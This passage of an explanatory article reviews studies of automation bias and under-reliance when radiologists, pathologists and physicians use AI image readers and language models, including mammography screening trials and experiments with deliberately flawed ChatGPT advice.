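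The description fits better when the answer is hard to check. Developers can reward a correct sum automatically, but for a reply about the merits of a reorganisation plan, they depend much more on ratings from people or an AI grader. Professionals often want a neutral second opinion on this kind of question. They can improve their chances of getting one by leaving their own view out of the prompt or by asking for the strongest case against it.

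## Radiologists and pathologists reading images with AI

People also defer to AI systems that don't converse or flatter. Image-reading software in hospitals may only mark a spot on a scan or give it a score, and its output doesn't depend on the doctor's opinion. If experts still follow its mistakes, automation bias doesn't require fluent language or flattery, although they may make it worse. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent language adds to the bias, but found no study that had tested this directly.

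### Wrong ratings on mammograms

The best-known experiment is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), in which Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, or breast X-rays. The radiologists rated each one on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a finding looks. Each image came with a rating supposedly from an AI system, which the researchers had simulated. The first ten ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

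| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, very experienced radiologists rated between five and six correctly on average, and inexperienced ones between two and three. Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that made the breast look more suspicious than it was. In clinical practice, such a mistake could send a healthy woman for further tests.

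The experiment showed that a wrong suggestion can sway even very experienced radiologists. It did not measure how much harm the suggestions did because, as Diagnostic Imaging notes, nobody read the mammograms without AI. The gap of 60 percentage points for inexperienced radiologists combines the benefit of right suggestions with the damage from wrong ones. If they would have rated 60% of the images correctly alone, right suggestions added about 20 points and wrong ones took away 40. If they would have rated only 40% correctly, the figures are reversed. The radiologists also gave no answers before seeing the AI's suggestions, so nobody can calculate their relative self-reliance.

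### Errors by real AI systems

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) used the natural errors of a commercial AI system. Ten readers from Britain's NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, first read 60 cases without AI. Six weeks later they read the same cases with the AI's marks, while cameras tracked their eyes.

The AI had failed to mark a cancer in 14 cases. The readers' median sensitivity, the share of these cancers they detected, fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI. These were omission errors, like those of the students whose monitoring aid gave no alert. The readers' eyes also fixed on points in these images slightly less often with the AI, 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47. This change is small compared with the drop in sensitivity, so some readers may have looked at a cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not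 marked it.

Readers correctly cleared more women without cancer when they used the AI, even in the 14 cases where it had raised a false alarm. They cleared 39% of these cases with the AI, compared with 21% alone. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when reading alone. Only two did so with the AI, although it had marked three spots. The marks had scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, and these low scores may have reassured the readers.

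Both results would follow if the readers had become less willing to recall women in the second round. No group read the cases twice without AI, so some of the change may have come from repeating the task.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of brain scans, found that false alarms misled mainly inexperienced readers. Without AI, these readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings, but they did so in only 7 of 30 when the AI falsely marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel). The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones. The study had only nine readers, so these figures are rough. Experienced readers can examine a false mark and reject it, but when the AI misses something, no mark prompts them to look. This may be why long experience did not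 protect the British readers from the cancers the AI had missed.

When the AI is right, its influence on where people look is useful. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that radiologists using AI detected breast cancer more accurately, and spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. This shift in attention would be dangerous if the cancer were in the part they looked at less.

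### Pathologists estimating tumour cells

Before a laboratory analyses a tumour's DNA, a pathologist estimates what percentage of the cells in the sample are cancerous. If there are too few, the test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested how AI affects this estimate. Their 28 participants were nearly all pathologists, and more than half had over 15 years' experience. They estimated the percentage in 20 images without AI, and again two weeks later with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

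The AI was a working system that made its own mistakes. It was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true figure, because 25% is the minimum for one common DNA test. They recorded automation bias when an expert was right alone but wrong after seeing an incorrect AI estimate. For example, if the true figure is 20%, a pathologist might first estimate 22%, then see an AI estimate of 40% and settle on 30%. The pathologist would then have accepted a sample that the first estimate correctly ruled out.

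This happened in 38 of the 560 assessments made with AI, or about 7%, which is within the 6% to 11% range that an earlier review found in other medical fields. In another 29 assessments, correct advice led an expert to fix a mistake. Harmful changes thus outnumbered helpful ones at the cut-off that decides what happens to the sample, but the estimates became more accurate on average. Their mean distance from the true figure fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

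The 7% is a share of all 560 assessments, including many in which the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong, so it doesn't measure how often experts followed wrong advice. If the expert had first been right and the AI wrong in 140 of them, for example, experts would have followed the wrong advice in 27% of those cases. The count may also include some changes the AI did not cause. Someone who estimates 24% one day may well say 27% two weeks later, and no group repeated the task without AI to show how often this happens.

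Rosbach and colleagues also measured anchoring, the tendency for a number that people have already seen to pull their own estimate toward it. A standard measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it completely. The pathologist who moved from 22% to 30% after seeing 40% has a weight of 8/18, or 0.44. This is close to the typical behaviour in the experiment. In a statistical model of the results, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44 and the expert's own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55. Experts could therefore end up on the wrong side of 25% by moving only part of the way toward the AI's number.

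The AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48 with the countdown. Wrong advice overturned a right answer 19 times both with and without time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger under time pressure, averaging 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4. The researchers did not test whether that difference could be due to chance because there were so few cases.

Giving the AI about half the weight is not necessarily a bias, because averaging two independent estimates of similar quality is sensible. An AI's estimate is also real evidence, unlike the irrelevant numbers used in classic anchoring experiments. The experts' shift toward the AI even when its estimate was worse than their own, though smaller, is stronger evidence of bias. But they could not be sure when the AI was worse, so the shift may partly have been reasonable caution. More experienced experts relied on the AI less, which would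 protect them from bad advice but could also make them miss good advice.

### Radiologists who gave AI too little weight

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists made the opposite mistake. The researchers asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays and estimate the probability of various abnormalities. Depending on the experimental condition, the radiologists also saw an AI system's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. Many of these abnormalities have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the radiologists' estimates with the combined judgement of five experienced chest specialists.

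The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, even though their answers moved about 18% closer to the AI's. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, improved their accuracy slightly.

To find out what went wrong, the researchers compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner who combines evidence by the rules of probability. Probabilities are easier to combine as odds, so that 20% becomes odds of 1 to 4. In simplified form, their model is:

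log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the AI's prediction is if the patient has the abnormality than if they don't. An ideal reasoner would have b and d both equal to 1, but the radiologists had a b of 0.26 and a d of 0.88.

Suppose a radiologist thinks an abnormality has a 20% probability, and the AI provides separate evidence that should multiply the odds by 4. The odds should rise from 1:4 to 1:1, or a 50% probability. With the weights from the experiment, the radiologist ends up at only about 30%. This is under-reliance, because the radiologist moves in the right direction but not far enough.

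People who give good evidence too little weight should still do better than people who have none. The AI sometimes made the radiologists' assessments worse because they also treated its prediction as independent of their own view, although both came from the same X-ray. A radiologist who has already taken a faint shadow into account may count it again when the AI's prediction reflects the same shadow. When the AI gave a probability of 20% to 60%, radiologists raised their estimates on average, while the ideal reasoner would have lowered them.

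AI assistance helped when the AI's prediction was confident that an abnormality was absent, or when the radiologists were unsure. It did harm when the AI's prediction was uncertain, or when the radiologists were already confident that nothing was there. These effects roughly cancelled out, and 48% of the radiologists improved with AI.

Agarwal and colleagues define automation bias as giving the AI more weight than one's own information, and on average their radiologists gave it less. But someone who gives the AI too little weight overall can still follow it in a particular case where it is wrong.

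The findings raise doubts about some proposed remedies. Dratsch suggested to the Radiological Society of North America that systems should show the probability of each output and that users should learn how the system reasons. The radiologists in Agarwal's experiment saw probabilities, learned how the researchers had developed the AI and how well it performed, and studied 50 examples of its output, but they still combined its predictions badly with their own. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless people can learn to do this better, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone.

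### Cancers found and missed in Swedish screening

Only a trial with real patients can show whether these mistakes outweigh the benefits of AI. The largest randomised trial is MASAI, which included about 106,000 women in Sweden. Normally, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software first scored the cancer risk of every examination from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one read the rest. The software also marked suspicious areas when the score was 8 or higher.

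*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, January 2026) followed with the final results, which covered interval cancers. Doctors diagnose these cancers after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years, so they indicate how many cancers screening misses.

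| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

In a breast cancer screening trial, radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and about the same rate of false alarms. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12% fewer interval cancers in that group. That matches the counts, but chance could explain the difference (p = 0.41), and the results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and it did.

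Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and a few might never have caused harm. Finding them earlier may still help, since most of the extra invasive cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The trial has not measured deaths.

MASAI compared two ways of organising screening and did not record how often a radiologist gave up a correct judgement, so its results do not show that the radiologists were free of automation bias. The trial also required some deference to the AI, because radiologists were instructed to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

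### Why the results differ

Experimenters who plant errors can control where they occur, but they may plant mistakes that no real system would make. A real system's errors probably occur more often on difficult images, where the doctor is also unsure. The planted errors in Dratsch's experiment may therefore have exaggerated or understated the problem. But they cannot fully explain the large effect, because the British readers also did much worse when a real system missed a cancer.

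How often the AI errs matters more for the overall result. In the British test, the AI had missed a cancer in 14 of 60 cases, but such misses are very rare in ordinary screening. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women in Germany. Radiologists found 45 cancers among the 262,055 examinations that the AI classed as normal, or about one in 5,800. This count excludes cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

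Suppose 60 of 10,000 women have breast cancer, and the AI marks 54 of these cancers and misses six. If the radiologists' chance of detecting the six falls from 71% to 39%, as in the British test, they miss about two more cancers. If the marks raise their detection of the other 54 from 75% to 85%, they find about five more. Screening improves overall, even though the radiologists are strongly biased when the AI misses a cancer. The 75% and 85% are invented, but the example shows how the findings of Dratsch and MASAI can both be true.

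Each error may also be harder to catch when errors are rare. A radiologist who has gone months without seeing the AI miss a cancer has little reason to look for a missed one, and a test in which nearly half the AI's answers are wrong cannot measure this effect.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

The studies also differ in whether doctors formed an opinion before they saw the AI's. Designers can require this with a cognitive forcing step, which makes people think before they can accept advice. Dratsch's radiologists saw the AI's suggestion while they read the image. In MASAI, radiologists saw the risk score from the start but were told to turn on the AI's marks only at the end of their own reading. Rosbach's pathologists gave their own estimates two weeks before they saw the AI's, so they may have forgotten them by then.

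The German study has the best measurements of this step in routine work. When the AI classified an examination as highly suspicious, it gave no alert until the radiologist had judged the images. If the radiologist found nothing suspicious, an alert then showed the location of the suspected cancer, and the radiologist had to accept or reject the alert. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts, accepted 1,077 and rejected 1,156. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses.

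The alerts led to the recall of 337 women who turned out not to have cancer. Median reading time was 99 seconds for examinations the AI flagged as highly suspicious, compared with 30 seconds for those it left unclassified, though part of the difference may be due to harder images. Because alerts appeared in fewer than 1% of examinations, they added little to total reading time.

Radiologists could see in the worklist which examinations the AI had labeled normal before they assessed the images themselves. They spent 43% less time on these examinations than on the others. In the AI group, they found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations with the label, or 1.3 per 10,000. In the control group, where nobody saw the label, they found 25 among 107,164, or 2.3 per 10,000. The difference could mean that the label made radiologists less careful, but the evidence is weak because few cancers were found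 and radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI.

Even so, the AI group had a higher overall detection rate, at 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women compared with 5.7 after adjustment for differences between the groups. Nobody in the study saw the alerts before reading the images, so the results cannot show how much of the benefit came from showing them afterward.

Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer also does not guarantee that people will reason well when they judge it again. In one part of Agarwal's experiment, 35 radiologists assessed 50 patients alone and then again with AI, and the overall findings held across the experiment's different designs. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists rated mammograms before they saw the AI's assessment. They changed ratings about as often because the AI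 had pointed out something they had overlooked as because they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI.

A stricter approach is to hide the AI's result from the radiologists while they read. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which two radiologists and an AI system assessed each examination separately. A high AI score sent the case to a joint meeting even if neither radiologist had noticed anything, and this worked better than conventional reading. This design protects the first readings from automation bias, but the radiologists still have to do all of them. The doctors at the meeting may also defer to the AI if they know it flagged the case.

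## Physicians given wrong advice by a language model

Unlike image-reading software, a language model can give a doctor a list of possible diagnoses with reasons for each, and the reasons can sound convincing even when the diagnosis is wrong. Researchers have tested how doctors respond, mostly with written cases instead of real patients. Doctors score much lower with wrong advice than with correct advice. They also lose points when they ignore correct advice. In one study whose results allow both mistakes to be counted, doctors lost more points by ignoring correct advice than by following wrong advice.

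### Errors planted in ChatGPT's advice

In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues at Lahore University of Management Sciences gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. They report the results in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, which later appeared in NEJM AI. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each case came with a recommendation from ChatGPT, running GPT-4o. The physicians could read or ignore it, and could also use their usual reference sources.

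Half of the physicians, chosen at random, received recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. The trial's registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and says trained doctors should be able to identify them. Three physicians then graded each answer without knowing which group it came from. They gave marks for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

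| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Most likely diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's cases came with sound advice. If that group did as well as the other on its three cases with sound advice, the difference in reasoning scores on the three flawed cases would be about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. If the errors did not affect the rest, the difference among those who read the advice would be about 40 points. Both figures are rough estimates, but they suggest that many physicians who read a wrong recommendation did not correct for it.

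Everyone in the trial had the training, so the trial cannot show whether training helps. Untrained physicians might have done worse. But even after 20 hours of instruction, including how to evaluate AI output, these physicians were still vulnerable to errors they should have been able to spot. Skitka's students also followed some wrong instructions after hearing about commission errors.

Other research has found doctors more resistant to wrong advice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which wrong AI advice with a fluent explanation lowered other participants' accuracy by about 21%, while physicians' accuracy held steady. Medical students deferred to the wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. The results may differ from those in Lahore because the physicians there had less experience with the kind of case they saw, or because the planted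 errors were harder to spot. No trial has varied both experience and the subtlety of the errors.

### Whether a colleague's mistake would do the same harm

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu dispute the conclusion that the Lahore trial showed doctors to be especially prone to trusting machines. Wrong information from a colleague also harms a doctor's reasoning, so the lower scores may not be due to the adviser being an AI. They add that the right response to advice depends on who is more accurate at the task. A doctor who is often wrong should usually follow an adviser who is usually right, even though this means accepting some of the adviser's mistakes.

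The trial's design cannot rule out either objection. Both groups had AI advice, so the gap between them combines the benefit of right advice with any harm from wrong advice, as in Dratsch's mammogram experiment. By the estimate above, physicians would score about 85% on a case with right advice and 57% with wrong advice. If they would also have scored 57% without advice, the wrong advice did no harm.

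An earlier trial by the same team gives some evidence for that possibility. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 AI-trained physicians scored 71.4% on average when they could use GPT-4o, compared with 42.6% when they had only conventional resources. If the physicians in the later trial would also have scored about 43% without ChatGPT, even those given the planted errors did much better with it. The comparison is loose, though, because physicians with unaltered AI advice scored 84.9% in the later trial and 71.4% in the earlier one, so the later cases may have been easier.

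The relative accuracy of doctor and machine also affects how to judge the physicians' behaviour. Anyone who had used ChatGPT for a few months would probably have found that its medical answers were right more often than wrong. The researchers then gave some of these people a version that was wrong half the time, without telling them which recommendations were flawed. A habit of trusting the answers, which served them well with the real ChatGPT, would have looked careless in the experiment. The trial is a fair test of whether physicians notice errors but a poor guide to how often ChatGPT's errors harm patients, because that depends on how often the real system makes them.

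The trial also did not include a human adviser, but an older experiment made this comparison. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, asked 265 physicians in the United States and Canada to diagnose eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis. Six suggestions were right and two were wrong. Human experts had prepared all of them, but the researchers told some physicians that they came from an AI system and others that they came from an experienced radiologist. Accuracy was about 40% better with right advice than with wrong advice among radiologists, and about 38% better among doctors in internal and emergency medicine. The stated source of the advice made no significant difference to either group's accuracy.

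This supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, and matches Cheng and colleagues' experiment with human and AI labels on advice about quarrels. Radiologists in the X-ray experiment rated the same advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, but this did not protect them from its errors. Some doctors were far more susceptible than others. About 28% of the radiologists got both of the X-rays with wrong advice wrong, and 28% got both right. Among the other doctors, about 42% got both wrong and 17% got both right.

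AI advice differs from a colleague's in more than its label. Gaube and colleagues point out that doctors usually ask a colleague after looking at the case themselves, whereas software may give its answer before they have formed a view. Doctors can also ask a colleague how sure he is. The experiment predates ChatGPT, so it cannot show how doctors compare a colleague's advice with a chatbot's longer argument.

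If the objection is right, it changes the remedy more than the risk. A hospital that thinks its doctors put special trust in machines would tell them how often language models are wrong. That warning would do little for doctors who follow any plausible suggestion they read before thinking the case through. Those doctors would need a reason to commit to a diagnosis first, or help in telling which suggestions to doubt.

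### A traffic light next to the advice

The Lahore team tested the second kind of help in another trial. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) gave 72 physicians trained in AI six written cases with optional advice from GPT-5.1. This time the advice for both groups contained planted errors in three cases. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw two cues when they opened it: ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, to remind them that it makes mistakes, and a numerical rating of each recommendation, with a coloured light.

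According to the registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the planned system chose the light's colour by averaging three confidence ratings for the recommendation, one each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy on the medical tests, orange if it was higher but short of 100%, and green only at 100%. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 85% and the three models give ratings of 95%, 80% and 50%, the average is 75% and the physician sees a red light.

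Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The benefit is probably real, but it could be anywhere from very small to large enough to offset most of the harm found in the first trial.

The researchers describe the cues as a nudge, a change in presentation that directs attention without restricting choice. But the light also gave physicians new information. Three models had examined each recommendation, and if they could recognise the planted errors, a red light was in effect a second opinion that the advice was wrong. Physicians could then have improved without thinking any harder, by trusting the light instead of the text. That would be useful, but they would still have been relying on a machine's judgment.

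The score also covered all six cases, so some of the gain could have come from physicians who would otherwise have ignored ChatGPT, as in the first trial, but accepted its sound advice when the light was green or orange. Reducing under-reliance in this way would be just as valuable as resisting errors, but it is a different effect.

A further experiment could test whether physicians mainly need a reminder to check or mainly need to know which answers are doubtful. One group would see the same warning on every case, a second group the real lights, and a third group lights in random colours. The first explanation would fit if the uniform warning worked as well as the real lights, and the second if only the real lights helped. The experiment would also have to score the flawed and sound cases separately, and show whether physicians with random lights became worse at both.

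The test was probably easier for the rating models than ordinary use would be, because the researchers had written the errors and GPT-5.1 was rating mistakes it had not made. In a clinic it would have to detect its own. The other two models might make some of the same mistakes. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's legal experiment, the models often agreed with each other when they disagreed with the court. A shared mistake could produce an orange or even a green light, and a doctor who had learned to rely on the colours would then have less reason to check.

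Confidence cues still look more promising than explanations, because a red light gives the reader a reason to doubt an answer, whereas an explanation adds reasons to accept it. *AI Consilium* (2026), which reviews this research, cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect. It also cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses they were shown, even though a fair number of the explanations contained errors.

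### Citations that seemed to support wrong answers

Many medical AI tools now cite the sources of their answers, in the hope that doctors will check them. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested what doctors do with such citations. The study, from the German Cancer Research Center, used a system called CORA, which searched dermatology guidelines and a textbook and answered from the passages it found.

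Forty-six physicians in dermatology from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first chose an answer alone. They then saw CORA's answer with its cited passages, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and decided whether to keep or change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%; 37 physicians improved and only one did worse. Across the 736 pairs of first and final answers, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

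Unlike the Lahore trials, the study recorded what each physician would have answered without the AI, so its data can be used to calculate relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR). The other figures in the table follow from the published counts.

| | Physician first right (521 decisions) | Physician first wrong (215 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right | 473: 467 stayed right, 6 ended wrong | 171: 110 corrected, so RAIR = 64.3% |
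| CORA wrong | 48: 31 kept the right answer, so RSR = 64.6% | 44: all ended wrong |

Six of the 23 lost answers cannot be due to over-reliance, because CORA had agreed with the physician's right answer. The passages may have confused these physicians, or the physicians may have entered their final answers incorrectly. The other 17 count as over-reliance.

CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. Physicians would therefore have scored about five percentage points higher by accepting every answer. With perfect judgement about when to accept, they would have reached 94%. Their actual score was 84 decisions short of that. Under-reliance, where a physician kept a wrong answer although CORA had offered the right one, accounts for 61 of those decisions, and over-reliance for 17. Despite the study's title, under-reliance led to more than three times as many wrong answers as over-reliance.

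The citations were strongly associated with both kinds of mistake. For each decision, Chanda and colleagues noted whether the physician had judged at least one passage to support CORA's answer.

| | Physician saw a supporting citation | Physician saw none |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced a wrong answer with CORA's right one | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept a right answer when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

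When a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 decisions. Without apparent support, they did so in 2 of 25. The 95% intervals for the share of decisions in which they kept their right answer run from 17% to 53% with apparent support and from 79% to 100% without it. With so few decisions, changing one would move either percentage by about four points. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain.

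It is also unclear whether the citations caused the physicians to defer. The researchers did not assign support at random, and the physicians judged the passages after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who already found the answer convincing may have been more willing to judge that the passage supported it. Hard questions may also have led to misleading passages and made physicians unsure of themselves. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would pair right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them or only match the topic, and with no passages.

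They explain the misleading passages by saying that a source can cover the right disease and drug without containing the fact that settles the question. Lawyers face the same problem when a link leads to a real decision that does not support the AI's claim. The physicians did read the passages, since they had to rate each one before continuing, and software had highlighted the relevant sentences. Reading them was therefore not enough to catch the error.

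Trusting a supported answer was still a reasonable policy. CORA was right on 92.9% of questions when at least two of three physicians found a supporting citation, and on 65.8% when they did not. In decisions where only the physician or only CORA was right, CORA was right in 121 of 144 with apparent support and 50 of 75 without it. Physicians rejected 92% of the unsupported wrong answers, but they also rejected 33 of the 50 unsupported right ones. Advising them to distrust CORA more would have lost more correct answers here than it saved.

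No group answered the questions twice without CORA, so some of the improvement could have come from thinking again. This effect was probably small, because none of the 44 wrong answers became right when CORA was wrong too, although those questions were probably harder and CORA's error may have led physicians away from the right answer. The study also had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations, so it cannot show whether the citations raised accuracy. Because the researchers hid the names of the sources, it also cannot show how much more persuasive a passage is when attributed to a well-known guideline.

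### Doctors who scored lower than the model alone

An earlier American trial suggested that doctors might get too little out of a language model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians an hour to work on up to six cases. All could use conventional resources such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, and half could also use ChatGPT with GPT-4. The cases came from real patients and had never been public, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training.

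The physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the same cases with a carefully developed prompt, its median score was 92%. Many people took this gap as a sign that doctors had ignored good advice.

The trial does not show that directly, because the physicians may never have received the advice that earned 92%. They wrote their own prompts, and 9 of the 25 with access to GPT-4 had used a language model at most once before. A physician who asks about the side effects of one drug will not get a full list of diagnoses to reject. The scoring could also have favoured the model, because it gave marks for written evidence for and against three diagnoses, which a model can produce within seconds. GPT-4's score came from only three runs through the cases, and it scored 16 points higher than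 the physicians without access to it, with a confidence interval of 2 to 30.

Later trials changed how doctors received the advice. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, reused the same cases with 70 clinicians and a customised version of GPT-4. The system analysed every case in full and listed where its analysis agreed and disagreed with the clinician's. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and the other saw it afterwards. Another trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, studied 92 physicians' decisions about treatment and further tests. The table compares these trials with Goh's and the earlier one from Lahore.

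| Trial | Conventional resources | With the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh: diagnosis, GPT-4 (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Treatment and testing, GPT-4 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Lahore: diagnosis, GPT-4o, after AI training | 42.6% | 71.4% | 11.5 points above physicians with it |
| Everett: AI's analysis first | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Everett: AI's analysis second | 75% | 82% | 87% |

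Access to the model clearly raised scores in every trial except Goh's. In the treatment trial and in Everett's, clinicians who used the model did not score significantly below the model alone. The comparison between Goh's trial and Everett's is the most informative because both used the same cases and scoring, and the model alone scored similarly in each. Everett's system produced a full analysis automatically, so clinicians did not have to know how to ask for one. This suggests that physicians in Goh's 2024 trial missed much of the benefit because they never obtained the advice, and less of it because they read the advice and rejected it.

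The comparison is between two separate trials, though, and clinicians had become more used to AI in between. Everett's figure of 75% also comes from the second-opinion group's answers before they saw the AI, so part of their improvement may be due to taking a second look. In that group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. All but one of the falls were by a single point. Whether the doctor or the AI answered first also influenced the AI, which is a separate problem from doctors following its mistakes.

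The treatment trial confirms that the scoring favours thorough writing, since longer answers tended to get higher marks. After adjustment for length, the physicians' gain from GPT-4 shrank from 6.5 points to 3.7. Physicians using GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case. The researchers suggest that using it may have made them pause and think about the patient, which would help even if the advice itself added nothing.

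In the earlier Lahore trial, physicians outscored GPT-4o in 31% of cases, according to LUMS, the university where Qazi works. He attributes this to warning signs and patient circumstances that the AI seemed to have missed. A doctor who accepted all of the model's advice would do worse in those cases, so doctors' judgement is still useful even though the model scored higher on average. But AI companies have released much stronger models since GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which has probably made mistakes rarer and ignoring good advice more harmful.

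*AI Consilium* reports a meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues that found the same general pattern. Clinicians with a language model did better on average than clinicians alone on several measures of diagnosis, but the benefit varied widely. The analysis also found substantial risks of bias, including a tendency to publish favourable results more often. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised trials have used written cases or structured tasks. But in a consultation, the doctor has to work out which questions to ask to get the facts that a written case already contains.

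### Advice about real patients

Studies in working clinics have so far found little sign that doctors defer wholesale to AI. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment with those of doctors who did not. A classifier could not reliably tell the two sets of notes apart, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. The researchers treat this as evidence that doctors did not simply adopt the AI's assessments. However, the notes would also look the same if doctors had ignored the chatbot or if its assessments had usually matched their own.

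A trial in Kenya gives clearer evidence of under-reliance. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues studied 103 clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care. About half, chosen at random, had a language model built into their electronic patient records. It read what they entered and showed a red alert when a diagnosis or treatment appeared wrong or harmful.

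Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the interval ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher. The AI did improve the written records, and expert reviewers were more likely to find the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate.

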